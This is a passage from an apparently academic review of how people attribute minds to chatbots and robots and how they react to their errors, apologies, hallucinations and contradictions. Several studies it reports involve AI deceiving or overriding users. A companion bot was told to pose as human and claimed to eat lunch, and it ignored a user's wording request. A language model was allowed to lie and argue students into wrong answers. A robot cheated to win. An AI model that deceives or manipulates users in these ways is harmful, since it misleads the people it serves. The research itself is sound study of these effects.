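People's views of language models show the same division. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities.

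People who had watched the companion video rated cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. For emotional capacities, which also included free will and having intentions, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62. The video had no measurable effect on ratings of physiological capacities such as feeling tired, which everyone rated close to 1. The machine and tool videos did not change ratings in any of the three categories.

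Less than five minutes of video therefore changed how much of a mind people saw in language models, although the models themselves had not changed. But even the companion group rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, so the video hardly persuaded them that the models have feelings.

Nine months later, the researchers repeated the study with 604 new participants and added a task in which a language model made errors. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response to each from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong and half contradicted themselves, so some had both faults, some had one and some had neither. One response stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there. Some participants rated the mental capacities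 of language models before this task, and others after it.

In the companion group, the average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.83 among people who had not yet used Theta and 5.41 among those who had. In the tool group, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. Ratings of emotional capacities didn't change. We would expect this if poor answers make a chatbot seem less intelligent but don't affect how capable of feeling it seems.

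The evidence is weak, though. Chen and colleagues found no reliable change across all four groups together. Two groups did change, with *p*-values of 0.042 and 0.015, but neither is below the 0.0125 that a standard correction for testing four groups would require. The study also had no error-free Theta for comparison, so perhaps any session of factual questions makes a language model seem less like a thinking companion, even without errors.

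If the errors did lower the ratings, the contradictions were probably responsible, because participants could see them. Participants agreed with Theta 85 per cent of the time when its response was consistent, but only 62 per cent when it contradicted itself. Whether Theta was right made no reliable difference to how often they agreed, presumably because the questions were too obscure for people to tell.

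The average rating for the five cognitive capacities included in both studies also fell, from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, even though language models improved a good deal in that time. Ratings may have fallen because people had become more familiar with the models, as Phillips and de Visser would predict, but the researchers also recruited the two groups in slightly different ways.

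### A month with "Day"

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for an average of 26 days with "Day", a companion the researchers had built from commercial language models. Day's hidden instructions told it either to stay on a subject and keep asking about it, or to get "bored" and change the subject at random. The researchers switched between these strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the participants experienced a sudden, unannounced change.

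Day's spontaneity made a strong impression. One woman said that when she is upset, ChatGPT just agrees with her and she continues to spiral. Day had instead said it was curious about a different subject, which gave her something else to think about, and this was why she described it as having "a mind of its own". Half of the participants felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda, largely because it asked so many questions.

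This seems to support the effectance prediction, but Day's behaviour came with an explanation. When a chatbot changes the subject because it is "bored", people get a mental explanation for the surprise, which they don't get when it changes the subject because it has lost track of the conversation.

Another participant asked Day to say "partner" instead of "boyfriend". Day kept using "boyfriend", saying that "partner" felt too formal. Yun and colleagues describe this as a failure to adapt that made Day seem more agentic. If Day had agreed to the change and gone back to "boyfriend" ten messages later, it would probably have seemed to have forgotten the request.

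Other faults made Day seem less like a person. It kept returning to old topics, and eight participants said this felt fake or scripted. Day was also instructed to pose as a human, and five people objected when it described doing physical things, such as making coffee. One of them said Day's claim to have eaten lunch should have made her feel more immersed, but had the opposite effect. These claims were the closest Day came to hallucinating, and users could tell at once that they were false.

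At the end, the researchers showed participants how Day worked, including the psychological profile it had compiled of each of them and its goals for their next conversation. All 22 saw their conversations differently afterwards, but not all of them thought Day seemed less like a mind. One decided Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another said people don't need to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum. Eleven became more sceptical about moments when Day had seemed to learn from them, yet 16 still thought it had adapted to them, and people kept saying it "wanted" depth.

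If people see a mind in a machine only because they lack a better explanation, explaining Day's behaviour should have stopped them from seeing one. But the researchers revealed goals and strategies, much the same kind of explanation participants were already using. Telling participants which messages no longer fitted in the context window would have been a better test. The study also had no version of Day without a strategy, and an interview about who was in control encourages people to talk about control.

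### Surprising success and surprising failure

People seem more likely to infer intention from bad outcomes than from good ones. In experiments by Carey Morewedge, which Waytz also describes, people played money games with an unknown partner. They were more likely to think the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer when they lost money or received an unfair share. Waytz attributes this to people looking harder for the cause of a bad outcome. The robot that cheated to win fits this pattern because it benefited at the player's expense.

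But Morewedge's participants were guessing what they were playing against. Chatbot users already know, so a loss can't lead them to conclude that their partner was a person. They can only wonder whether the machine meant to do it, and most chatbot failures benefit nobody. The woman who gets opposite answers about her two medicines has been badly served, but she can't easily find a motive that would explain both.

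Surprising success, such as an unusually good memory, makes a chatbot seem more capable, whereas apparent cheating makes it seem to want something. People don't need a hidden motive to explain a good memory. Six of Day's users treated its memory as a sign of agency. One of them said it made Day seem like a person but also like a robot, because people don't always remember so much.

The effectance prediction is therefore most likely to hold when a chatbot does something unexpected that could serve a purpose, such as refusing a request or steering the conversation, especially if the user depends on the chatbot and doesn't know how it works. Contradictions and forgetting are more likely to make it seem mindless, particularly once users are familiar with them, unless the chatbot gives a reason that makes them look deliberate. For example, a user will probably think a chatbot is out of date if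 it recommends a restaurant that closed years ago, but may start to wonder whose interests it serves if it recommends an expensive one that advertises with its developer.

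## Does seeming human soften or sharpen the reaction to errors?

Designers can make a chatbot seem more human without making it more reliable, for example by giving it a name and a face. It's hard to tell from CASA whether this makes people more or less forgiving when the chatbot fails. More social cues should bring a more social response, but laughing off a colleague's mistake and shouting at him are both social responses. Researchers have argued for both outcomes, and some experiments support each.

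### To err is human

In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that when a chatbot seems human, people see its minor errors as normal, much as they would if a shop assistant sent them to the wrong aisle. They therefore don't look for a cause, which makes them less likely to react badly. Two experiments generally supported this. When participants saw the chatbot as more human, an error did less to make the situation seem abnormal, and they were less inclined to look for a cause and stayed more satisfied. Brendel and colleagues recommend human-like design especially for chatbots run by language models, which they expect to make more errors than scripted ones.

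Earlier experiments suggest the same. In a study of 421 participants, *Even the Wisest Machine Makes Errors* (Riquel, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) compared two designs of a flawed chatbot. The more human-like design led to more positive emotions, which made people more satisfied with the service.

It's less clear that forgiveness is the reason. Hildebrandt, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Who's Bad?*, varied both the chatbot's design and whether it made errors. People who found the chatbot more human felt it met their expectations better and were less inclined to complain about it to others. But they were no less angry or frustrated, and the benefit didn't depend on whether the chatbot made errors. If a human-like chatbot does better even when nothing goes wrong, people may simply prefer it. Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis (2024), in *Is It Me, or Is It You?*, found in two experiments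 with 252 participants that how human a chatbot seems affects people's satisfaction through their feelings, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result on anger.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate when researchers rely on how human a chatbot seems to its users. *Understanding the Impact that Response Failure has* (Diederich, Lembcke and Brendel, 2021), an experiment with 169 participants, found that a chatbot seemed less human after it failed to respond properly. A chatbot may therefore still seem human to someone because its error didn't bother them, rather than the error not bothering them because the chatbot seemed human.

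The kind of error probably matters as well. *Imperfectly Human*, a set of studies with 3,399 participants, found that an agent seemed more human and more helpful when it made a typing error and corrected it. Seeming human probably won't excuse a chatbot that invents court cases, because people rarely make that kind of error, though they often make typing errors.

### Higher expectations

People may also expect more of a chatbot when it seems human. When someone falls short of our expectations, which psychologists call an expectancy violation, we may judge them more harshly than if we had expected little. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on customer service chatbots in *Blame the Bot* and found that it mattered most when customers were already angry.

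In one experiment, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. For half of them, the story included extra annoyances, such as being passed from one representative to another. They then dealt with either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", who had a face and said "I". Both asked the same questions and ended by saying that a representative would be in touch. A companion study used a sad story instead of an annoying one. The table gives the average satisfaction rating out of five stars.

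| Customer's mood | Automated service | "Jamie" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Angry customers liked Jamie, the friendly chatbot, less than the automated service, while sad customers liked Jamie more. The difference for neutral customers was small enough to be due to chance. A bad mood alone therefore doesn't explain the angry customers' reaction. Crolic and colleagues argue that anger, unlike sadness, makes people want to overcome obstacles and punish whoever is in the way.

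Another experiment measured expectations directly. Before the chat, 171 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they expected the chatbot to take action, be proactive and so on, and afterwards they rated how far it had done so. We can write the disappointment as

disappointment = expectation before − assessment after.

The gap between expectations and later assessments was 1.62 points for Jamie and 0.85 for the automated service. Most of that difference came from expectations, which were 0.56 points higher for Jamie. Later assessments were only 0.21 points lower for Jamie, which could easily be chance. Angry customers were also less willing to buy the camera after dealing with Jamie, rating their intention at 2.73 out of 7, compared with 3.57 for the automated service. But the analysis didn't show that expectations affected angry customers' intentions more than those of neutral customers, as the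 theory predicts.

In the last experiment, Crolic and colleagues had all participants read an annoying story, then warned half of them not to get their hopes too high. Without the warning, people rated the company 3.90 out of 7 after dealing with Jamie and 4.63 after the automated service. With the warning, they rated it 4.32 after Jamie and 4.25 after the automated service. The warning therefore removed Jamie's disadvantage, but about half of the change came from lower ratings after the automated service. If disappointment alone determined the ratings, lowering people's expectations shouldn't have reduced those ratings.

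Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 real sessions with a phone company's chatbot, about 7.5 per cent of which customers had rated. Using the chatbot's name was associated with lower satisfaction among customers who used angry words, but not among those who didn't. The researchers took use of the name as a sign that the customer was treating the chatbot as human, but it may sometimes have been a sign of exasperation, as when a parent says a child's name before telling them off.

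Human-likeness doesn't seem to annoy people by itself. In the first experiment in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023), 175 people used either a human-like chatbot or a plainer one. Both worked without errors, and the researchers saw no more frustration or aggression with the human-like one. Crolic and colleagues likewise found that Jamie did no worse than the automated service with angry customers when it solved their problem.

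However, we can't learn much about outright errors from their results, because neither chatbot gave false information and the customers were angry before they started chatting. The results apply more to someone who opens a chatbot after an hour on hold than to someone whose chatbot has just invented a source.

### Expecting a machine to be perfect

People can also be harder on a machine than on a person for making the same mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 participants to use application data to predict how successful business students would be, and built a statistical model to make the same predictions. Each participant first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, how their own had turned out, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

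The model was more accurate than the participants but far from perfect. Among participants who saw both sets of results, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and their own by 27. Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. The equivalent figures for people's confidence in their own forecasts were 2.70 and 2.47, which was not a significant difference.

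This may partly show that people forgive themselves easily. In a later experiment, participants chose between the model and another person. Confidence in the person fell from 3.11 to 2.79 after participants saw that person's results, and confidence in the model fell not much more, from 3.30 to 2.86, after they saw the model's. Participants were still relatively lenient towards the person, given that the person's errors were larger than the model's and seeing those errors didn't significantly reduce how often participants bet on the person.

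Algorithm aversion is therefore a reaction to seeing an algorithm err, not a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that others often cite the work on algorithm aversion as if it were about how much people use algorithms in general. They found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement.

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Seeing a machine make a mistake then changes their opinion of it more than seeing a person make one, because they already know that people make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues list a desire for perfect forecasts among the reasons earlier writers had suggested, mostly without testing them. *Understandable Robots* (2022) describes a similar common belief that robots act without error. If this explanation is right, seeming human should soften the reaction to a machine's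 errors, because people would no longer expect it to be perfect.

### Does trust in human-like agents last longer?

Three experiments by de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, supported that prediction. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less the more human the agent was, especially when people were more uncertain. The researchers called this "trust resilience". When the agents tried to repair trust as a person might, the differences between them largely disappeared.

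The experiments were meant to settle a disagreement between CASA and theories of automation, in which people respond to machines differently than they do to people. The results fell between the two positions, as people treated a machine more like a person the more it resembled one. CASA already includes a similar idea in its first condition, which concerns social cues.

In a less successful replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice was always right at first and always wrong by the end. Trust fell differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Each person got advice from all four agents, so if the words were spread evenly, each agent gave only about six recommendations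 at each level of reliability. That may be too few for trust to build up and then resist a fall.

The original result may also depend on who takes part. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, studied current AI systems in several countries. More human-like design made people anthropomorphise AI more, but its effects on their trust and engagement differed by country. These results make it risky to assume that human-likeness affects trust the same way everywhere, though the study wasn't about errors.

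### Likeable but unreliable robots

A competent person who spills their coffee can become more likeable, which social psychologists call the pratfall effect. CASA predicts that a competent machine will also benefit from a small blunder, and some robots do. *Understandable Robots* describes an experiment by Mirnig and colleagues in which a robot made an error unrelated to its task. People liked it more than a faultless robot and thought it no less intelligent.

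According to the same source, Salem and colleagues found that people considered a faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, and Ragni and colleagues found that people considered one less competent and less intelligent. These results don't contradict Mirnig's, because people can like someone whose directions they wouldn't follow. A researcher who asks only whether people like a robot could conclude that errors are harmless, or even useful, and miss that people have stopped relying on it.

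The gain in liking isn't dependable either. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), people built something with a robot called Baxter, which gave some of them faulty instructions. Their liking for the robot didn't change significantly in either group. Five people thought the robot had made mistakes when it hadn't, and one person who received faulty instructions noticed nothing wrong.

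Whether people recognise an error can matter more than how bad it is. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot moving objects. After each video, people bet on either the robot or a coin toss, so a bet on the robot suggested they thought it would succeed more than half the time. They lost more confidence in the robot when it dropped an object or froze than when it chose the wrong object or place, and they mistook some of the wrong choices for successes. Similarly, a chatbot's invented reference may not reduce trust until someone looks it up.

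After the robot failed, two videos of it succeeding restored people's willingness to bet on it. Participants in the forecasting experiments were less forgiving, but they could bet on a human instead, while the only alternative for Violette's participants was a coin. People may be more likely to keep using a chatbot that makes occasional errors if the alternative is doing the work themselves than if a colleague is free to help.

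### Apologies, explanations and promises

An apology usually helps when a person makes a mistake, so CASA predicts that it will also help when a machine does. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested this with 54 people who each solved six shape puzzles with a robot. The robot failed in three of them, by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or not picking one up. It then either carried on as though nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to make any repairs, or apologised, described exactly what had happened and made any repairs itself.

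Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 before any failure and 5.69 after the first. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the problem than if it ignored it. Acknowledging a freeze made no measurable difference, perhaps because the robot had already recovered. The vague apology did about as well as the exact one, even though it left the participant to fix the mistake. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference between them, but it suggests that a chatbot doesn't need to fully diagnose its error before saying that it may have got something wrong.

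The evidence on language models is less direct. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) had 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user pointed it out, then choose between pairs of apologies. A "rote" apology was just "I'm sorry". An "explanatory" one added the cause of the mistake, and an "empathic" one mentioned the trouble the mistake might have caused.

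People preferred explanations overall, and when the chatbot had given the wrong time for a reservation. When it had steered Alice towards teaching and nursing because she was a woman, they preferred empathy, and some saw the explanation, which referred to biases in the training data, as an excuse. When it had invented a citation, people slightly favoured explanations, but no preference was statistically significant. The comparison closest to significance, between the explanation and the rote apology, had a *p*-value of 0.040, above the threshold of 0.017 after correction for multiple tests.

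When a chatbot explains why it invented a citation, the explanation can reduce blame without restoring trust, because the cause it gives may be permanent. The chatbot told Alice that it makes mistakes because it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them. That is honest, but it also gives her a good reason to expect the chatbot to invent something again. One participant wouldn't have been angry about the citation but would probably have stopped using the chatbot, expecting the same mistake again.

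The more participants wanted to understand and control chatbots, the more likely they were to choose explanations. The odds rose by about 22 per cent with each extra point on a seven-point scale, which fits the idea of effectance motivation. People who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies. CASA allows for this because it doesn't require people to believe that a machine has a mind, although sympathy might seem worthless from something that can't feel it. However, the researchers tested eight characteristics for each of three types of apology, so we would expect about one of the 24 results to look significant by chance.

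Every conversation in the study included an apology, followed by a correct answer that left Alice satisfied. The study therefore shows which apologies people prefer, but not whether apologising works better than a plain correction. Saying nothing is probably a bad idea, though. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research in which users took a language model's silence after an error as abandonment or social withdrawal.

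Researchers disagree about whether a machine should take the blame for its errors. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), Bai and Chen found that a robot repaired trust best by blaming outside factors for its failure. But Ashktorab and colleagues cite work in which accepting responsibility preserved trust better than shifting the blame. They also cite a study by Kim and Song that may explain the disagreement. Human-like agents did better when they blamed themselves, and machine-like agents when they blamed their surroundings. We may expect a person to admit fault but readily accept that a machine failed because of something external, such as a bad connection.

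Promising to do better is riskier. In research that Tabatabaei and colleagues review, a robot that made this promise regained more trust than one that only explained its failure, but if it failed again, trust fell further than if it had said nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies and explanations also become less effective as failures accumulate. A chatbot that has forgotten a user's nut allergy should therefore be careful about promising to remember it, because the product may not save the information and the user will be more annoyed if the chatbot forgets again.

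### When each effect is stronger

The two mechanisms can both be right if people expect different things of humans and machines. Dietvorst's participants judged accuracy, on which people may hold machines to a higher standard. Crolic's participants were asked whether the chatbot would take action, be proactive and say things to calm them down, which people expect more from a human. Making a chatbot seem human may lead people to expect less accuracy but more understanding.

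This would make human-likeness helpful for some errors and harmful for others. If a chatbot called Jamie gets a museum's closing time wrong, the user may think anyone could have made that mistake. But if Jamie forgets which guest can't eat nuts, the user may feel that Jamie wasn't listening. Few people would feel that way about a search form. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of error, so this is a guess, though it fits the results.

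The size of the error should matter too. Brendel and colleagues limited their argument in *Artificial Normality* to minor errors, while Crolic's customers were left with an unsolved problem shortly before a trip. Higher stakes probably make people even less forgiving. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work showing that people easily forgive small robot failures but regain only some of their trust after a failure that disrupts a task or threatens safety. The business school article *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust*, from INSEAD Knowledge, argues that a failure also feels more like betrayal when the AI seems to have more agency. In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks reports that the marketing researcher Srinivasan similarly expects companies with humanised algorithms to face more negative responses when something goes wrong.

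The effect of repeated errors is harder to assess. In the puzzle study, 18 people saw the same failure three times and 36 saw three different ones. After the second failure, people who had seen two different failures judged the robot less intelligent than those who had seen the same one twice. This difference had disappeared by the third failure, and trust never differed significantly. This is weak evidence that people mind unpredictable failures more than familiar ones. But repetition can also make people angry, and Crolic's results suggest that anger turns human-likeness into a disadvantage, so a friendly name might soften reactions to a chatbot's first mistake but worsen them by the fourth.

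Seeming human may affect reactions to errors differently in newer chatbots. Crolic and colleagues thought that people might stop being disappointed once chatbots conversed well enough, but that this was some way off. Language models now converse very well, even without a name or a face, but people probably expect more of them too, so the gap between expectations and performance may not have closed. Because modern chatbots already converse so well, adding a name and a face is a smaller change than it was for the scripted service in Crolic's experiments.

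CASA explains reactions to apologies, broken promises and likeable blunders well, because people respond to each in much the same way when a human is involved. It can also explain trust resilience, although the replication leaves that result in doubt. Algorithm aversion is harder to explain, because if people simply applied human rules to machines, they shouldn't lose more confidence in a model than in a person who makes larger errors. A supporter could reply that a statistical model gives too few social cues for CASA to apply, but this only explains why people don't treat the model as a person, not why they treat it more harshly.

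To explain Crolic's results, we also have to know what people expected. People punish other people who disappoint them, and CASA can extend that rule to machines. But we can't predict anything from the rule until we know what people expected, and CASA doesn't cover what they expect of a machine that seems human. Researchers have to measure those expectations separately, preferably before the machine makes its first mistake.

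## How do users react to hallucination, contradiction and forgetting?

People can't forgive an error or get angry about it until they notice it, and language models' errors are often harder to notice than those of the robots and scripted chatbots in the research on forgiveness. Users catch an invented fact only if they already know the truth or look it up, and they catch a contradiction only if they remember the earlier answer. Forgetting is usually easier to catch, because people know what they told the chatbot.

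People don't react to an error they haven't noticed, so neither CASA nor any other theory of reactions applies to it. The error can still do harm, and the reaction may come much later, as when a judge's clerk can't find a case that a lawyer cited weeks earlier.

### Noticing a hallucination

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot giving either a correct or a wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The errors were obvious to anyone who knew the subject. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high. But on a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. They doubted the medical answers more than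 the others, whether the dose was correct or dangerous.

People might detect errors more easily in a conversation than from a screenshot, which gives them little information. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, let people question the chatbot. Students first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time.

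The table shows the share of students who accepted the model's fifth answer. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment, with 123 students, but not in the other, with 128.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

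Students who were told the correct answers became more wary of a model that had misled them, but most still accepted its fifth answer. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

Students had felt unsure about the fifth question, which made it easy to change their minds. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues chose a final question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had received feedback, the model persuaded 67 per cent of those it had helped before and 21 per cent of those it had misled. Among students without feedback, it persuaded 38 and 48 per cent respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

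The students did have some sense of what was false. In the experiment without feedback, the model that was always wrong won them over in 53 per cent of the early conversations in which it disagreed with them, compared with 83 per cent for the model that was always right. They seem to have doubted some of its claims without concluding that the model was unreliable. The model may also have been more persuasive than the chatbots most people use, because the researchers had told it to argue as effectively as it could and had allowed it to lie.

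People spot errors more easily when the errors are easy to check. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students catch false citations but tend to miss flawed reasoning, because detecting it requires knowledge of the subject. The same paper cites research in which medical trainees were only 55 per cent accurate at detecting hallucinations, and even less accurate in complex clinical cases.

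Even an easy check can fail if people misread the result. In a laboratory study, *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), ChatGPT directed a participant to a "Zigzag" menu option that the software didn't have, and the participant kept trusting the chatbot. Someone who can't find a menu option may well assume they are looking in the wrong place. Most people in the earlier research on equipment malfunctions also blamed themselves.

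### Trust after a hallucination

People's trust can fall sharply once they learn of an error. After collecting the first ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Participants had trusted correct answers only 0.08 standard deviations more than wrong ones, but the gap then grew to 1.94 standard deviations. Among the many participants who had also seen a sign of the chatbot's confidence, such as a label or a percentage, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points on the five-point scale after they learned the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points after they learned it was wrong.

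We should expect ratings to fall sharply in an experiment like this. Participants had seen one answer from an unfamiliar chatbot, and they rated the chatbot again knowing that the answer was wrong. They had no other experience of it to weigh against the error.

People describe less dramatic reactions when they recall everyday use. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about using ChatGPT. About two-thirds said they had come across hallucinations. When asked about the effect on their trust, 49 per cent reported no change, 20 per cent a slight fall and 31 per cent a large fall.

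One reason for the difference may be that regular users have seen many good answers. A simple rule for estimating reliability, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is

estimated reliability = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2).

This gives 50 per cent for a chatbot that someone has never used, and a wrong first answer lowers it to 33 per cent. After 98 right answers in a row, the estimate is 99 per cent, and a wrong answer lowers it only to 98. So a user who keeps trusting a chatbot after one hallucination may be reasonable, provided she would have noticed any others.

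Some people's trust may also have stayed the same because it was already low. One of Ryser's respondents had been "very skeptical from the beginning". Others relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions but not for anything important. "Unchanged" trust can therefore mean several things, and people don't reliably remember how much they used to trust something.

A few respondents lost trust during the survey, when they learned from an example that AI hallucinates. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This reaction isn't clearly social. People go back over everything a friend has told them when they discover that the friend has been lying for years, but they would also doubt their past measurements if they discovered that their kitchen scales were faulty.

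### A mistake or a lie?

We can't use CASA to predict how much people will blame a chatbot for an invented fact unless we know whether they see it as a lie, a bluff or an honest mistake. Jones and colleagues asked about two of these. Students who had received feedback on a model that was always wrong knew it was often wrong. But on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave similar ratings to the possibility that it had made errors (5.7) and to the true explanation, that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). They evidently knew they shouldn't rely on the model, but didn't know whether to treat it as incompetent or dishonest.

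Ryser and colleagues found little sign of the anger that a lie would provoke. Only 9 per cent of their respondents described an emotional reaction, and these included worry and irony as well as annoyance. The survey was mainly about trust, though, so people may have been angrier than they reported.

In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a newer language model with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone receiving advice learned the correct answer after each conversation. Nobody told them whether their adviser was human, but 94 per cent of those who had talked to the model recognised it as an AI. Across all the conversations, people followed the model's advice 83 per cent of the time and the human advisers' advice 65 per cent of the time.

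The adviser's record also mattered more when the adviser was the model than when it was a person. On the final question, the model persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right before and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, not a significant difference. If people judged both kinds of adviser by the same rule, a poor record should have reduced their persuasiveness by about the same amount. However, the human advisers wrote much shorter messages and often had to defend answers they didn't believe, so their arguments may have been too weak for a good record to help.

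### Knowing that chatbots make things up

Many people know that chatbots hallucinate, but that doesn't mean they can spot a hallucination. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026). They started from a list of 14 "failure modes", or recurring ways generative AI goes wrong, ranging from hallucination and biased data to malicious use and the resources AI consumes. The survey covered 12 of them, with two everyday scenarios for each. All but one of the scenarios featured an invented chatbot called Waso.

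Half the participants read only what someone was using the AI for, and had to suggest something that could go wrong. About 27 per cent of their answers mentioned hallucination and 28 per cent mentioned other poor output, such as wordy or robotic writing. Few mentioned failures by developers, such as in how they collect data or explain a model's limits. Li and colleagues think people are most aware of the failures they can see in a chatbot's replies.

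The 27 per cent figure probably understates how many people know about hallucinations, because participants had to suggest only one problem and many scenarios pointed towards a different one. When Ryser and colleagues asked directly, 82 per cent of respondents knew the concept. But awareness is not universal, and one of Li's participants described AI as "non biased and fact based".

The other half of Li's participants read about a failure and rated how likely it was in real life. They tended to rate failures caused by users, such as students handing in essays written by a chatbot, as more likely than failures of the technology. Everyone who read about the essays rated that scenario very likely, but only one person gave the same rating to a chatbot that responds with gibberish.

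Contradiction and forgetting aren't on the list of 14. A participant who thought of either would probably have ended up in the category for poor output, so we can't tell from the survey how many people have these failures in mind.

Surveys also leave out the errors that people don't notice, so someone who never checks a chatbot's answers could honestly report that it makes no mistakes. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about four in five said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month. Almost everyone said they checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

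### Contradictory answers

Someone who gets opposite answers about whether two medicines can be taken together can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about medicine. This may be why people who used Theta, the error-prone model Chen and colleagues invented, reacted to its contradictions but hardly to its falsehoods. People who had watched the video presenting language models as machines were even less likely to rely on the contradictory responses, so how seriously people take a contradiction may depend partly on what they think a language model is.

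Theta's contradictions were hard to miss because they appeared within a single response. Most users never ask a chatbot the same question twice, so they don't see that its answers vary. Researchers can reveal this variation by showing several answers at once. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) reports that doing so had no significant effect on what people thought of the system. Participants compared the answers to check them, and welcomed disagreement more when they had asked for advice. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) cites research in which conflicting answers helped people understand the subject but lowered their opinion of the AI's abilities.

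We can't learn much from either result about the woman with the two medicines. When people see several answers side by side, they can treat them like opinions from different friends and find the disagreement useful. The woman got conflicting answers from the same source at different times.

*User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* describes an experiment on inconsistency over time. Thirty-one graduate students answered verbal reasoning questions, like those in American graduate admissions tests, with help from what they believed was an AI chatbot. The researchers controlled its replies and varied their style between questions, so that some were standard and others were long, unstructured or ambiguous. Afterwards, the students rated how inconsistent the chatbot had been and how this had affected their trust and learning.

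Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (correlation 0.62) and more harm to their learning (0.50), but neither rating was related to how many questions they got right. Hallucination, by contrast, often leaves people misinformed but with their trust intact.

The study is too small to show that performance was unaffected. With 31 students, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The link between inconsistency and trust is also weaker evidence than it looks, because students reported both in the same survey, and someone who disliked the chatbot would probably have rated it poorly on everything. Every student saw all four styles, so there was no consistent chatbot for comparison. Since only the style was meant to vary, the study is better evidence about a chatbot whose manner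 keeps changing than about one that reverses its advice.

### When one success misleads

A chatbot can also be inconsistent in what it can do. People see it handle one task and guess how it will handle others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of guessing the "human generalization function". They compare it to how we judge a person's expertise after a few conversations.

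Let *b*(*x*) be a person's belief, as a probability, that a model will answer question *x* correctly. The person then sees the model's answer to a different question, *x*′, and revises that belief to *b*(*x* | *x*′). The human generalization function gives the revised belief, and the effect of seeing the answer is

change in belief = *b*(*x* | *x*′) − *b*(*x*).

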